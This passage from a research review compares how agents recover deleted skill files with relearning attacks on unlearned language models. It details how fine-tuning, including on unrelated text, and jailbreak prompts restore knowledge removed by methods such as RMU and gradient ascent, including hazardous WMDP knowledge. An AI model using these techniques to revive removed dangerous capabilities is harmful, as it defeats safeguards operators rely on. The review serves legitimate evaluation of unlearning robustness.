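The restored text gives the agent part of the answer rather than a hint, so the agent can follow the expert's instruction without remembering anything. The recovery shows that the missing lines mattered, but not whether the models could have produced them with a little prompting.

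These fractions also measure recovery from bad rewriting, which isn't quite the same as recovery from deletion. The experimenters didn't run SkillsBench without skills. On LogicBench the difference hardly matters, because the models did about as well with the rewritten skills as with none. On MedCalc-Bench, however, the models scored 81.1 percent with no skill, more than with the rewritten ones. Measured from that score, restoring the items outside the prior recovers 2.0 of 8.6 points, a fraction of 0.23 instead of 0.40.

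Restoring every lost item still left 30 percent of the SkillsBench loss. The restored skills still contained whatever the models had added over thirty rounds, and the experimenters appended some items to the end because they couldn't tell where those items belonged. Either could explain the remaining loss.

The experimenters conclude that an expert's skill is valuable largely for the content a model doesn't write by itself. The SkillsBench averages support this less strongly than they seem to, because the models had lost more of this content than of the rest. The published loss rates imply that about 2,550 items of this content were restored per model, compared with about 1,430 other items. The gains were 8.8 and 4.4 points respectively, so the gain per item was nearly the same.

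The evidence is better for GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, which ran these tests repeatedly. Restoring the items outside the prior raised their pass rates by 10.4 and 7.9 points, respectively, while restoring the other items raised them by 3.2 and 2.9. By the same rough calculation, each item outside the prior raised the pass rate 2.1 and 1.7 times as much as each of the other items. The earlier deletion test, which removed equal numbers of words, supports the same conclusion.

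The contrast was sharpest on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. These agents follow a written company policy instead of a skill, and much of each policy consists of rules a model can only guess at, such as the 500-dollar rule. After thirty rewrites of the policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate had fallen from 64.0 to 25.6 percent. Restoring the lost items outside the prior raised it to 48.2 percent, but restoring the other lost items instead gave only 23.2 percent. GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 72.6 to 18.9 percent, then scored 37.8 percent with the first restoration and 19.5 percent with the second. The test covered only two policies, so this may not hold for others.

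### Whether the rest of a skill brings back the missing part

A fragment could also work as a hint, if reading part of a skill reminds the model of the rest. The rewriting experiment offers some evidence on this, because the model could read all the surviving text in every round. Of the items that the models lost in their first rewrite of the SkillsBench skills, only 6 percent of those outside the prior were present again after thirty rounds, compared with 30 percent of the others.

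So the surrounding text rarely led the models to restore what only the expert had supplied. But nobody had told them that anything was missing. They were trying to improve the document and had a target length. A model told to fill the gaps might do better.

Web search seems to help somewhat with rewriting a deleted skill. On MedCalc-Bench, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy was 7.0 points lower with the rewritten skill than with the original when it rewrote the skill without web search, and 4.3 points lower when it had web search. Some of the content recovered with web search may come from the web rather than the model.

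More attempts don't replace the missing text either. GPT-5.6-Luna attempted each SkillsBench task at least sixteen times with the expert's original skill and at least sixteen times with the rewritten version from round thirty. Its estimated chance of passing a task at least once in sixteen runs, averaged over the tasks, was 75.3 percent with the original and 63.2 percent with the rewritten version. That gap of 12.1 points is close to the 13.2-point gap for a single run. The model passed fourteen tasks at least once with the original but never with the rewritten version, and two tasks showed the reverse.

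The agent learned nothing from its failures in these separate runs, unlike in the trial-and-error experiments. Repeated attempts still help an operator who can check the answers, because sixteen attempts with the damaged skill solve far more tasks than one attempt with the original, which solves 39.9 percent of them.

### How short a skill can become before it stops working

No experiment seems to have varied the size of a hint directly, for instance by giving an agent a tenth of a deleted skill, then a quarter, then half. The closest research shortens skills to save tokens.

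Gao and colleagues shortened the bodies of 600 skills by an average of 39 percent and report that quality rose by 2.8 percent. Their tool separates core rules, which the agent always loads, from supporting material such as background and examples, which it can open when needed. In a sample of 90 skills, only 38.5 percent of the items were core rules. This suggests that an agent could lose much of a typical skill without harm, but the 39 percent doesn't measure how much someone could delete, because the agent can still open the supporting material and the tool tests and corrects each shortened skill. Gao and colleagues also aimed to maintain performance rather than find how much could be removed before it fell.

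Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, address that question more directly. They ran 40 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, three times each, using no skill, the original skill, and five shorter versions. For one version, a program selected a subset of the expert's sentences. For three others, a language model rewrote the skill as plain text or structured notes. In the last, called partial loading, the agent received only part of the material.

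| What the agent received | Average length (tokens) | Pass rate (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Partial loading | 2,080 | 34.2 | 0.47 |
| Structured notes by the small model | 2,525 | 32.5 | 0.37 |
| Plain-text rewrite by a larger model | 2,785 | 37.5 | 0.68 |
| Structured notes by a larger model | 2,981 | 29.2 | 0.16 |
| Some of the expert's own sentences | 3,566 | 44.2 | 1.11 |
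| Original skill | 4,550 | 42.5 | 1 |

Longer versions of the skill didn't always work better. The agent did worse with the larger model's structured notes than with the partial selection, even though the notes were over 40 percent longer. The expert's own sentences worked as well as the full skill even with about a fifth of the text missing. This fits the finding that models drop valuable details when they rewrite a skill. However, with 40 tasks, none of the differences between skill versions remained statistically significant after Xu and Wu corrected for multiple comparisons. For example, the pass rate was 8.3 points lower with partial loading than with the original, with a 95 percent interval from −17.5 to 0.

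The choice of model mattered more than the version of the skill. GPT-5.5 passed 55.8 percent of runs with the structured notes, while the smaller model passed 42.5 percent with the complete original skill. An operator who has lost part of a skill could therefore make up for it with a stronger model, although GPT-5.5 cost 4.6 to 6.5 times as much per task.

Even general guidance can restore a lot of the lost capability. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, compared skill documents at several levels of detail, from statements of principle to step-by-step checklists. Providing a document at any of these levels raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 26.7 to 36.0 points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 18.0 to 26.0 points, while the level of detail made much less difference. But someone who condenses a skill into principles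 can pick the right ones from the full skill, whereas the principles left after a deletion may not be the ones the task needs.

More detail doesn't help every model. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), two models of the same size attempted household tasks in a simulated text environment. Gemma3-4B did best with concise skills, and Qwen3-4B did best with moderately detailed ones. Like the need for the skill, the amount of text needed to recover a capability therefore depends on the model.

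A partly recovered procedure might be worse than none. *Skill-Use* (2026) scored how closely agents followed their skills in 779 runs and compared each run with one on the same task without skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 did worse than agents with no skill, apparently because they committed to a prescribed tool or format but didn't finish the procedure. These agents had the complete skill, so an agent with only half the text may behave differently, but it could make the same mistake if it learned which tool to use and not how to finish the job.

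### Related skills as substitutes

An agent that has lost a specialised skill may manage with a similar one. Liu and colleagues tested this by having agents search a collection of 34,198 public skills and keep five for each of 84 SkillsBench tasks. In one condition, the collection included the skills experts had written for these tasks. In another, the researchers removed those skills, so the agents could find only skills written for other purposes.

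In another condition, the agent adapted the five skills before the scored attempt. It read the task, attempted a solution, judged its own work without seeing the verifier, and combined the useful parts into new skills. The table shows pass rates in percent, with recovery fractions in brackets.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
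| Found by search, experts' skills removed | 38.4 (0.19) | 19.8 (−0.12) | 19.7 (−0.07) |
| The same, after adaptation | 37.9 (0.16) | 23.1 (0.08) | 21.5 (0.09) |
| Found by search, experts' skills included | 40.1 (0.30) | 33.5 (0.68) | 26.7 (0.56) |
| The same, after adaptation | 48.2 (0.81) | 26.7 (0.29) | 30.8 (0.93) |
| Experts' skills supplied directly | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |

Without the experts' skills, related skills recovered almost none of the lost performance. Claude opened a skill in only 16 percent of its 252 runs and gained 3 percentage points, or about 8 runs. The other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models waste effort on unhelpful instructions that a stronger model ignores.

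Adapting the skills didn't fix this. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores were 3.3 to 3.5 without the experts' skills and 3.8 to 4.0 with them. They conclude that adaptation makes relevant material more useful but doesn't supply knowledge that the material lacks. The coverage scores are close together, though, so they are only a weak explanation for the different results.

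Related skills can help with more ordinary tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no expert skills of its own, skills from the collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7 to 61.4 percent, and adapting them raised it to 65.5 percent. In one task, the agent had to split a neural network's computation across several processors. One public skill explained how to divide the network's weights, and another showed how to write custom gradient functions. Neither was enough alone, but the agent merged them into a skill that led to a correct solution.

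Some of the improvement from adaptation may come from the practice attempt, since Liu and colleagues didn't test the attempt without retrieved skills. Terminal-Bench tasks also differ from cases where a skill was deleted, because nobody had written specialised skills for them.

A public guide to quarterly reports wouldn't contain the company's rounding rule, but the company's own expense skill might mention part of it. For private knowledge, a skill from the same organisation is probably a better substitute than a skill on the same subject.

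### Copies that survive the deletion

An agent that finds and reads a complete surviving copy of the skill loses nothing, whatever the model knows, but it may not find the copy. When the experts' skills were still in the collection of 34,198 skills, Claude recovered less than a third of the gain by searching for them. It opened a skill in 44 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent when it had the experts' skills from the start. A copy in a folder that the harness checks at startup is much easier to find, because the agent sees its name and description automatically.

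Some skill managers leave such copies behind by design. In AgentScope, a framework for building agents, deleting a skill from a user's personal library doesn't remove it from workspaces that already have it. According to AgentScope's *Delete Skill*, those workspaces keep their own copy because installing the skill extracted its files there. An agent in one of them can still use the skill.

The software-security company Chainguard documents a command, *chainctl skills uninstall*, that removes a skill from a user's machine. By default, it deletes only the current project's copy. If there is also a global copy, the command leaves it in place and prints a warning, and the user has to run it again with a special option to delete that copy. Neither run changes the registry, so a user with access could presumably install the skill again.

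This behaviour is reasonable for ordinary software management, since people may not want a change in one project to break another. But an operator who wants to remove a capability from an agent has to check every location its harness loads skills from. An experiment on deletion needs the same check, because an agent that loads a leftover copy will seem to have recovered the skill from memory.

Public skills are even harder to remove because people share them by copying folders. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found only 1,877,981 distinct texts. The other 50.5 percent of files were exact duplicates. Deleting one of the collected files at random would therefore leave an identical copy elsewhere at least half the time. Copies of the same SKILL.md can come with different scripts and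 reference files, though, so the rest of the folder might not match.

Exact matching also misses some copies. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes an Anthropic skill for making PowerPoint files. The skill's instructions appear unchanged in 41 copies across 35 repositories, but each copy has a different header, so a program that compares whole files finds no matches. Someone searching for leftover copies of a deleted skill would have to compare the instructions without the headers.

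Deleting a skill at its source probably doesn't delete the copies. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the dated history of public repositories to trace who had copied skills from whom. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories through twelve generations of copying. Only 20.9 percent of copies followed a later edit of their source. Seddik measured edits, not deletions, and owners of copies might act faster if they heard that a skill was dangerous. But they would first have to know where their copy came from, which skill registries don't track (*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, 2026).

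Copying is also uneven. Seddik found that 64.2 percent of the repositories shared no skill with any other, so the average of one duplicate in two is a poor guide to whether a particular skill has copies. Deleting every copy of a popular design guide is practically impossible, but a skill that one team wrote for itself may exist in only one place. A surviving copy may work less well than the original if a model has been maintaining it, since a single rewrite without feedback lowered pass rates by an average of 7 points.

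The company's reporting skill was never public, so any leftovers are on its own systems, where they may include traces of it as well as complete copies. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents could rebuild revoked skills from traces left on the system. Its cases were constructed, so they show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

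## Relearning attacks on unlearned models, and how far the comparison holds

Deleting every copy of a skill file doesn't change the model's weights, which may hold some of the same knowledge from training. Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from the weights directly, and relearning attacks test whether it is really gone. A little fine-tuning often brings most of it back. These results are only a limited guide to how easily a capability will return after someone deletes a skill file, because the two kinds of removal differ.

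### How a relearning test works

A relearning test has five steps:

1. Researchers test the original model on the material they want to remove and on other material it should keep.
2. They apply an unlearning method.
3. They repeat both tests. If the method worked as intended, only the first score has dropped.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on a small set of texts or questions.
5. They run the tests a third time to see how much has returned.

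Unlearning by gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on text the model should keep. A third method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when a prompt involves the unwanted subject. After any of these, the model may stop giving an answer that its weights still encode.

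Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what real removal would mean. They consider questions that general knowledge can't settle, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The correct year is 1948. If it had been 1949, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers use relearning as an indirect test. If the answer comes back and the fine-tuning could not have supplied it, the weights must have held it all along.

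### Separating recovery from teaching

Researchers need to check that the fine-tuning itself didn't supply the answers. If they fine-tune a model on the removed facts and then ask about those facts, even a model that never knew them will do well. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) identify this flaw in an earlier experiment, which used the first three Harry Potter books for relearning and then asked some questions that those books answer. Measuring how quickly the facts return doesn't solve the problem either because, as Deeb and Roger explain, there is no reliable baseline for how much training a model would need to learn the facts if they had really been removed.

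The control in both papers is to fine-tune on part of the removed material, or on related text, and then test on facts that the fine-tuning text doesn't contain.

In one test, Hu and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small model that had learned 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors. They used gradient ascent to unlearn all 200, then fine-tuned the model on some of the pairs, leaving out every pair that mentioned one chosen book by each author. They then checked whether the model could name the missing books. One was "Le Petit Sultan", a title nobody could guess from its author's other books. The model gave that title before unlearning, "Tensor Law" after unlearning, and "Le Petit Sultan" again after relearning.

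The second test used Llama-2-7B and the Harry Potter novels. The relearning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", but the relearned model could still produce her name. In both tests, the relearned models produced the missing names more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went further. More fine-tuning didn't always raise the success rate, which fell after 40 steps in the test with invented authors.

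Relearning can also work with text from outside the removed material. Hu and colleagues tested this on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that none contained a direct answer to a test question. In one example, GPT-4's rating of a model's answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after relearning.

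Deeb and Roger made the control stricter by using facts that can hardly be inferred from one another. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, then fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. They compared gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and their main results include only models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on other material.

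Three of the datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of historical events, general academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge. On these, relearning recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. Even when RMU damaged the model enough to lower its accuracy on other material to 25 percent, relearning restored high accuracy on historical dates.

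Deeb and Roger's 88 percent figure is the relearned model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. The recovery fraction used for skills would first subtract the unlearned model's score from both accuracies. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent, the unlearned model 30 and the relearned model 62. Their recovery rate is 62/70, or 0.89, while the recovery fraction is (62 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.8. A relearned model that guessed among four answers and scored 25 percent would have a recovery rate of 0.36, although it had recovered nothing.

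This matters for their fourth dataset, which consists of random birth years for invented people that the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the accuracy recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent for the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, that rate means an accuracy of at most about 35 percent. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the two methods may have removed nearly all of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse, and they warn that tests on such knowledge can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

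They also checked that relearning can recover knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, to 98 percent accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 percent, and relearning on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent, a recovery fraction of about 0.76.

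A failed relearning test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, and add that their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because it's hard to split an ability into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Accuracy that fell to zero and came back

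Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report one of the most complete recoveries. They used gradient ascent over 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and GitHub code from the model Yi-6B. Accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then tried five ways of restoring it.

| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on removed material (%) |
|---|---|
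| Compressing the weights to lower precision (quantization) | 0.00 |
| Five examples of removed material in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03 |
| A jailbreak prompt | 0.03 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 78.21 |

The model in this test had lost much more than the removed material. Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when the model also loses what it should keep, and this test belongs in that category. At a slightly gentler setting of the same method, the model's accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent and its score on school maths problems fell from 39.6 percent to zero. Fine-tuning returned both scores to about their original levels. A model with scores that low can hardly use a prompt for anything, so the failed prompts are little evidence that only access to the weights can bring back knowledge in unlearned models that still work.

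Earlier experiments on models in better condition had different results. Deeb and Roger cite one in which researchers recovered unlearned Harry Potter knowledge just by changing the format of the questions, and another in which hand-written jailbreaks got hazardous information from a model unlearned with RMU.

The return to 78.2 percent could partly reflect new learning, since the study's standard relearning procedure uses the removed material itself. Xu and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment, varying the source and amount of the fine-tuning text. One column gives the amount of text as a share of the removed material's size, and the others give accuracy on the removed material.

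| Amount of text | Removed material (%) | Retained material (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning on the full amount of unrelated text restored 65.7 of the 78.9 lost points, even though such text can't teach a model the contents of particular abstracts. Much of what the model needed must therefore have remained in its weights. Some of that was probably a general ability to handle English and code, which any working language model would have. Applying the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the removed material would show how much was specific memory, as Deeb and Roger's test with unseen birthdays did.

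After relearning, some models were more accurate on the removed material than they had been before unlearning. With one milder method, accuracy rose to 83.8 percent, almost 5 points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve how a model organises knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the model had extra training on the same text. If so, part of the apparent recovery elsewhere in the study is also new learning.

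The researchers also explain that a model can score zero without losing its knowledge, because a small change to the last layers, which turn internal activity into words, can ruin the output while leaving the earlier layers nearly intact. To measure deeper changes, they tracked how far the model's average internal activity moved from its original position. At a moderate setting, it moved 11.5 units and accuracy recovered to 80 percent. At a harsher setting, it moved 133 units, and relearning on all the removed material restored only 2.1 percent. The harsher setting had also destroyed the model's other abilities, which didn't return either.

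Besides particular texts, Xu and colleagues tried to remove an ability. They used gradient ascent on a collection of maths problems to suppress the maths ability of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. After six unlearning requests, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had fallen from 80.1 percent to zero, and relearning raised it to 83.2. On a harder set called MATH, it recovered only 5.1 of the original 9.0 percent. After a hundred requests at a somewhat stronger setting, both scores stayed at zero even after relearning.

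### Damage that looks like resistance

An unlearning method can appear to resist relearning because it has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) proposes detecting this by measuring, before and after unlearning, how sensitive the model's weights are to three kinds of text: the target text, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia.

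They then ran relearning attacks on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that 11 methods had treated to remove hazardous knowledge. The results fall into three groups.

| State after unlearning | Change on target text (%) | Change on general text (%) | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged (3 methods) | Up to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working (5 methods) | 6.1 to 7.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
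| Badly damaged (3 methods) | 2.8 to 14.2 | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The damaged models regained almost nothing, but they had also lost much of their general ability, as the large change on general text indicates. The target score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the knowledge had gone for good.

Among the working models, the one unlearned with RMU regained 27.4 points. Ataee and Triantafillou report only the gains, but the fraction recovered can be roughly estimated from the damaged models. Those models lost between 55 and 59 percent of their original accuracy on the target questions and ended at chance, which is 25 percent with four choices. The original accuracy was therefore about 56 to 61 percent. RMU had removed 48.4 percent of that, or 27 to 29 points, so relearning restored nearly all of the loss.

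Across the 11 models, those with more internal change on the target text tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But three of the models had barely changed, so they had no lost accuracy to regain. The five models in which unlearning worked had changed by similar amounts, yet their gains ranged from 5.9 to 30.2 points, and they had also lost very different amounts of accuracy. The correlation may therefore be better evidence of which methods had any effect than of whether internal change predicts recovery.

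This also explains an apparent disagreement with Xu and colleagues, who found less recovery after larger internal changes. They compared moderate changes with very destructive ones, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou found more recovery where a method had changed the target area and left the rest of the model working. A collapse in scores doesn't by itself rule out recovery. Some of the models Xu and colleagues tested recovered fully after losing nearly all their abilities, while the Yi-6B models that stayed near zero after gradient ascent had changed far more internally.

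The almost unchanged models are a partial control. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so it added little to what the original model knew. It might still teach more to a model that lacked the knowledge, which is why testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning is more convincing.

### Evidence that some removal lasts

Some models resist relearning without being broken. Xu and colleagues tested WAGLE, a method that limits its changes to the weights that matter most for the material being removed. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B's accuracy on the removed material had fallen from 78.9 to 27.8 percent. Relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 percent, a recovery fraction of 0.07. Accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, so the model was damaged somewhat but still worked.

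In a milder version of the test, WAGLE reduced accuracy on the removed material to 37.8 percent. Fine-tuning on half of the retained material then raised it to 46.9 percent (a fraction of 0.22). With unrelated text, the fractions were 0.16 for a Qwen model and 0.21 for a Llama model.

These are lower than the 0.83 that relearning on unrelated text reached after gradient ascent, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Gradient ascent had left the model able to do almost nothing, so much of that 0.83 may come from repairing its general abilities. The model treated with WAGLE had less general damage to repair. More importantly, the WAGLE tests used none of the removed material for relearning, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of it was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues accordingly call the result only "seemingly irreversible".

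Other unlearning methods are designed to make relearning harder. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, define the relearn margin as the smallest change to an unlearned model's weights that brings the unwanted behaviour back. Their method, PRISM, aims to widen this margin. During unlearning, it repeatedly searches for nearby weights at which the knowledge would return, and trains the model so that it doesn't return there either. They report that PRISM withstands several kinds of attack better than earlier methods. With a wider margin, recovery takes a larger change to the weights, but the knowledge may still be in them.

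Such defences can also fail against a more persistent attacker. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, another method meant to hinder fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they fine-tuned it to the same accuracy they could reach by fine-tuning the original model.

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is never to train on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. In 2024, Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering the data and repeating pretraining as impractical because the datasets are so large. Where filtering succeeds, the model has no hidden knowledge for relearning to recover, so an attacker would have to obtain the missing material and teach it to the model.

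### What a deleted skill leaves in the weights

Deleting a skill file doesn't change the weights, so they still support whatever they supported before. No relearning attack is needed to show this. Skill experiments have to determine whether the weights ever held the knowledge, while in unlearning experiments the question is whether it survived a change to the weights.

In an unlearning experiment, the original model answers the questions without help, which shows that the knowledge was in its weights. An agent's score with a skill file doesn't show this, because the agent could read the file. The gain from a skill measures how much better the agent did with the file than without it. When relearning recovers 99 percent of an unlearned model's accuracy, it restores an ability the model once had by itself. An agent that completed a task using an expert's skill may never have been able to do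 it alone.

The comparison works best for knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. The agents in SkillsBench that tried the wrong flood method may well have known the right one, much as an unlearned model may still encode a fact it no longer states. In both cases, a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Fine-tuning on related facts may bring it out in the unlearned model, and a single well-chosen question may do so in the agent.

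The reasons for failure differ as well. An unlearned model may fail to recover a capability because unlearning damaged the model. Deleting a skill file can't do that, so an agent that still fails after many attempts either lacks some of the file's content or hasn't found a way to use what it knows.

### Content that was only in the file

Deeb and Roger's definition also applies to the company's rounding rule. The rule never appeared in the model's training data, so the weights would be the same if the company had chosen 1,000 dollars instead of 500. The mutual information between the weights and the rule is therefore zero. Once every copy of the skill and every other record of the rule are gone, fine-tuning on other material cannot bring the rule back.

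For example, the model that had never learned the invented birthdays couldn't answer questions about some of them after training on the others. The same applies to a skill's arbitrary names, private settings and other content outside the model's prior, if its weights don't contain them.

This makes file deletion final in a way that is hard to demonstrate for unlearning methods, but only for private content. Even then, if the company or the model's provider later trained a model on records of the agent's work, the rule could enter that model's weights, and deleting the file would no longer remove it.

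An agent could still find a rule that is absent from its weights, because the finance software could reject its wrong guesses. Most of the trial-and-error experiments with skills allow this kind of help, whereas a relearning test with a good control excludes it because the fine-tuning text must not reveal the answers.

### Who can attempt a recovery

Relearning requires changing the model's weights. Hu and colleagues describe two possible attackers, one who has the weights of an openly available model and one who can use a provider's fine-tuning service. A user with neither kind of access can't run the attack, however much knowledge the weights still hold.

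An agent can re-derive a skill through ordinary use, by writing a new version, trying it out and revising it. It does better with feedback, but nobody has to change the weights. This makes recovery possible in many more settings, including at a company that rents a commercial model and can't fine-tune it. The agent may even start rebuilding the skill without being asked, because its first attempt at a task failed.

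The results are also stored in different places. Relearning changes the model itself, so anyone who receives a copy of the changed model also gets the recovered knowledge. Re-derivation usually produces another file, which an operator can find and delete, but the agent can still write the file and may do so again.

The two cases aren't entirely separate, since changed question formats and jailbreaks have recovered some unlearned knowledge through prompts alone. Fine-tuning on a few records of successful runs could also help an agent that has lost its skill file. If the agent then did better on new tasks, the experimenter would have to work out how much the records had taught it, as in unlearning research.

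### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Even perfect unlearning may not stop a model from using the removed knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that if someone supplies the knowledge again in the prompt, the model can act as if it had never forgotten it. Hu and colleagues mention that recovery through the prompt is conceivable but didn't test it.

The failed attempt with five examples in the prompt doesn't refute this argument, because those examples came from the removed material in general and weren't meant to contain the answers to the test items. The model was also too damaged to make much use of them. A fair test would give an unlearned model that still reads and reasons well a document containing the removed facts, then ask about them.

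Skills normally work by putting knowledge in the prompt, so restoring a deleted file restores the knowledge with no special technique. The comparison with unlearning holds well here, because neither deleting a skill nor unlearning a fact necessarily removes the general abilities a model needs to use the information once it is supplied again. In both cases, others may still have copies of the information.

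But supplying the complete knowledge doesn't show what the weights contained, and neither does restoring an expert's missing lines to a damaged skill. In both fields, experimenters have to withhold the answer to find out what the model retained.

### Borrowing the control for skills

Skill researchers could adapt the control from relearning studies by deleting a skill, giving the agent some of its items, and testing it on tasks that depend on the others. If the agent did better than with an unrelated text of the same length, the items it received would have helped it recall or work out the rest. The rewriting experiments were similar, but nobody had told those models that anything was missing.

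The control would suit house rules, file names and numerical settings better than procedures. Those details are often independent, so knowing one reveals little about the others. But a large part of most skills is procedure, and someone who knows the first and last steps of a procedure can often work out the steps between. An agent that completed one after a hint might therefore be reasoning rather than remembering. Deeb and Roger excluded abilities such as coding for this reason.

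Skill researchers could also borrow the comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. They can't easily find a capable model that knows nothing about floods or regulatory filings, but they can invent a procedure that no model has seen. To recover it from a title or a few fragments, an agent would have to work it out from those hints or from feedback. Comparing how well the agent recovers invented skills and real ones would give a rough idea of how much the weights contribute.

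### The recovery fractions side by side

The recovery fraction can be calculated the same way for both kinds of experiment. The first four rows of this table cover deleted skills, and the last four cover unlearning. Scores are percentages, measured before removal, after removal and after the recovery attempt.

| Source | Help with recovery | Scores | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Skills the model wrote itself | 61.2 → 43.0 → 34.9 | −0.45 |
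| Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Related public skills | 51.2 → 35.4 → 38.4 | 0.19 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One example task and one revision | 74.5 → 10.2 → 31.1 | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | A background document, tests and verdicts | 53.5 → 30.6 → 71.1 | 1.8 |
| Deeb and Roger, deliberately hidden birthdays | Fine-tuning on other birthdays | 98 → 35 → 83 | 0.76 |
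| Xu and colleagues, gradient ascent | Brief fine-tuning | 78.9 → 0.0 → 78.2 | 0.99 |
| Xu and colleagues, gradient ascent | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 78.9 → 0.0 → 65.7 | 0.83 |
| Xu and colleagues, WAGLE | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 0.07 |

The unlearning fractions are mostly higher, but the rows come from a few experiments and their scores measure different things. They don't show that unlearned knowledge generally comes back more completely than a deleted skill.

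SkillsBench tasks give no partial credit, so recovering most of a skill may not raise an agent's score. If a task depends on eight details and an agent has an independent 90 percent chance of recovering each one, it will pass only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). On a question-and-answer test of the same details, it would average 90 percent.

The lowest plausible score also differs. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, but an agent without the relevant knowledge will usually pass no tasks. Accuracy on abstracts and code is different again, because a model can score fairly well on text it wasn't trained on if its training covered the language and the subject.

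An agent can also pass a task without recovering the deleted content. The rebuilt skills in the fourth row beat the experts' skills, which suggests that the agent found other methods that worked better on those tasks. But the question about the World Health Organization has only one right answer, so a model can answer it correctly only by giving the forgotten date.

Finally, deleting a skill file lowers the score because the agent loses the file's help, whereas unlearning can lower it through a combination of suppressed knowledge, erased knowledge and general damage to the model. Repairing that damage counts as recovery. The 0.83 for unrelated text probably includes a good deal of such repair, which has no equivalent when someone deletes a file.
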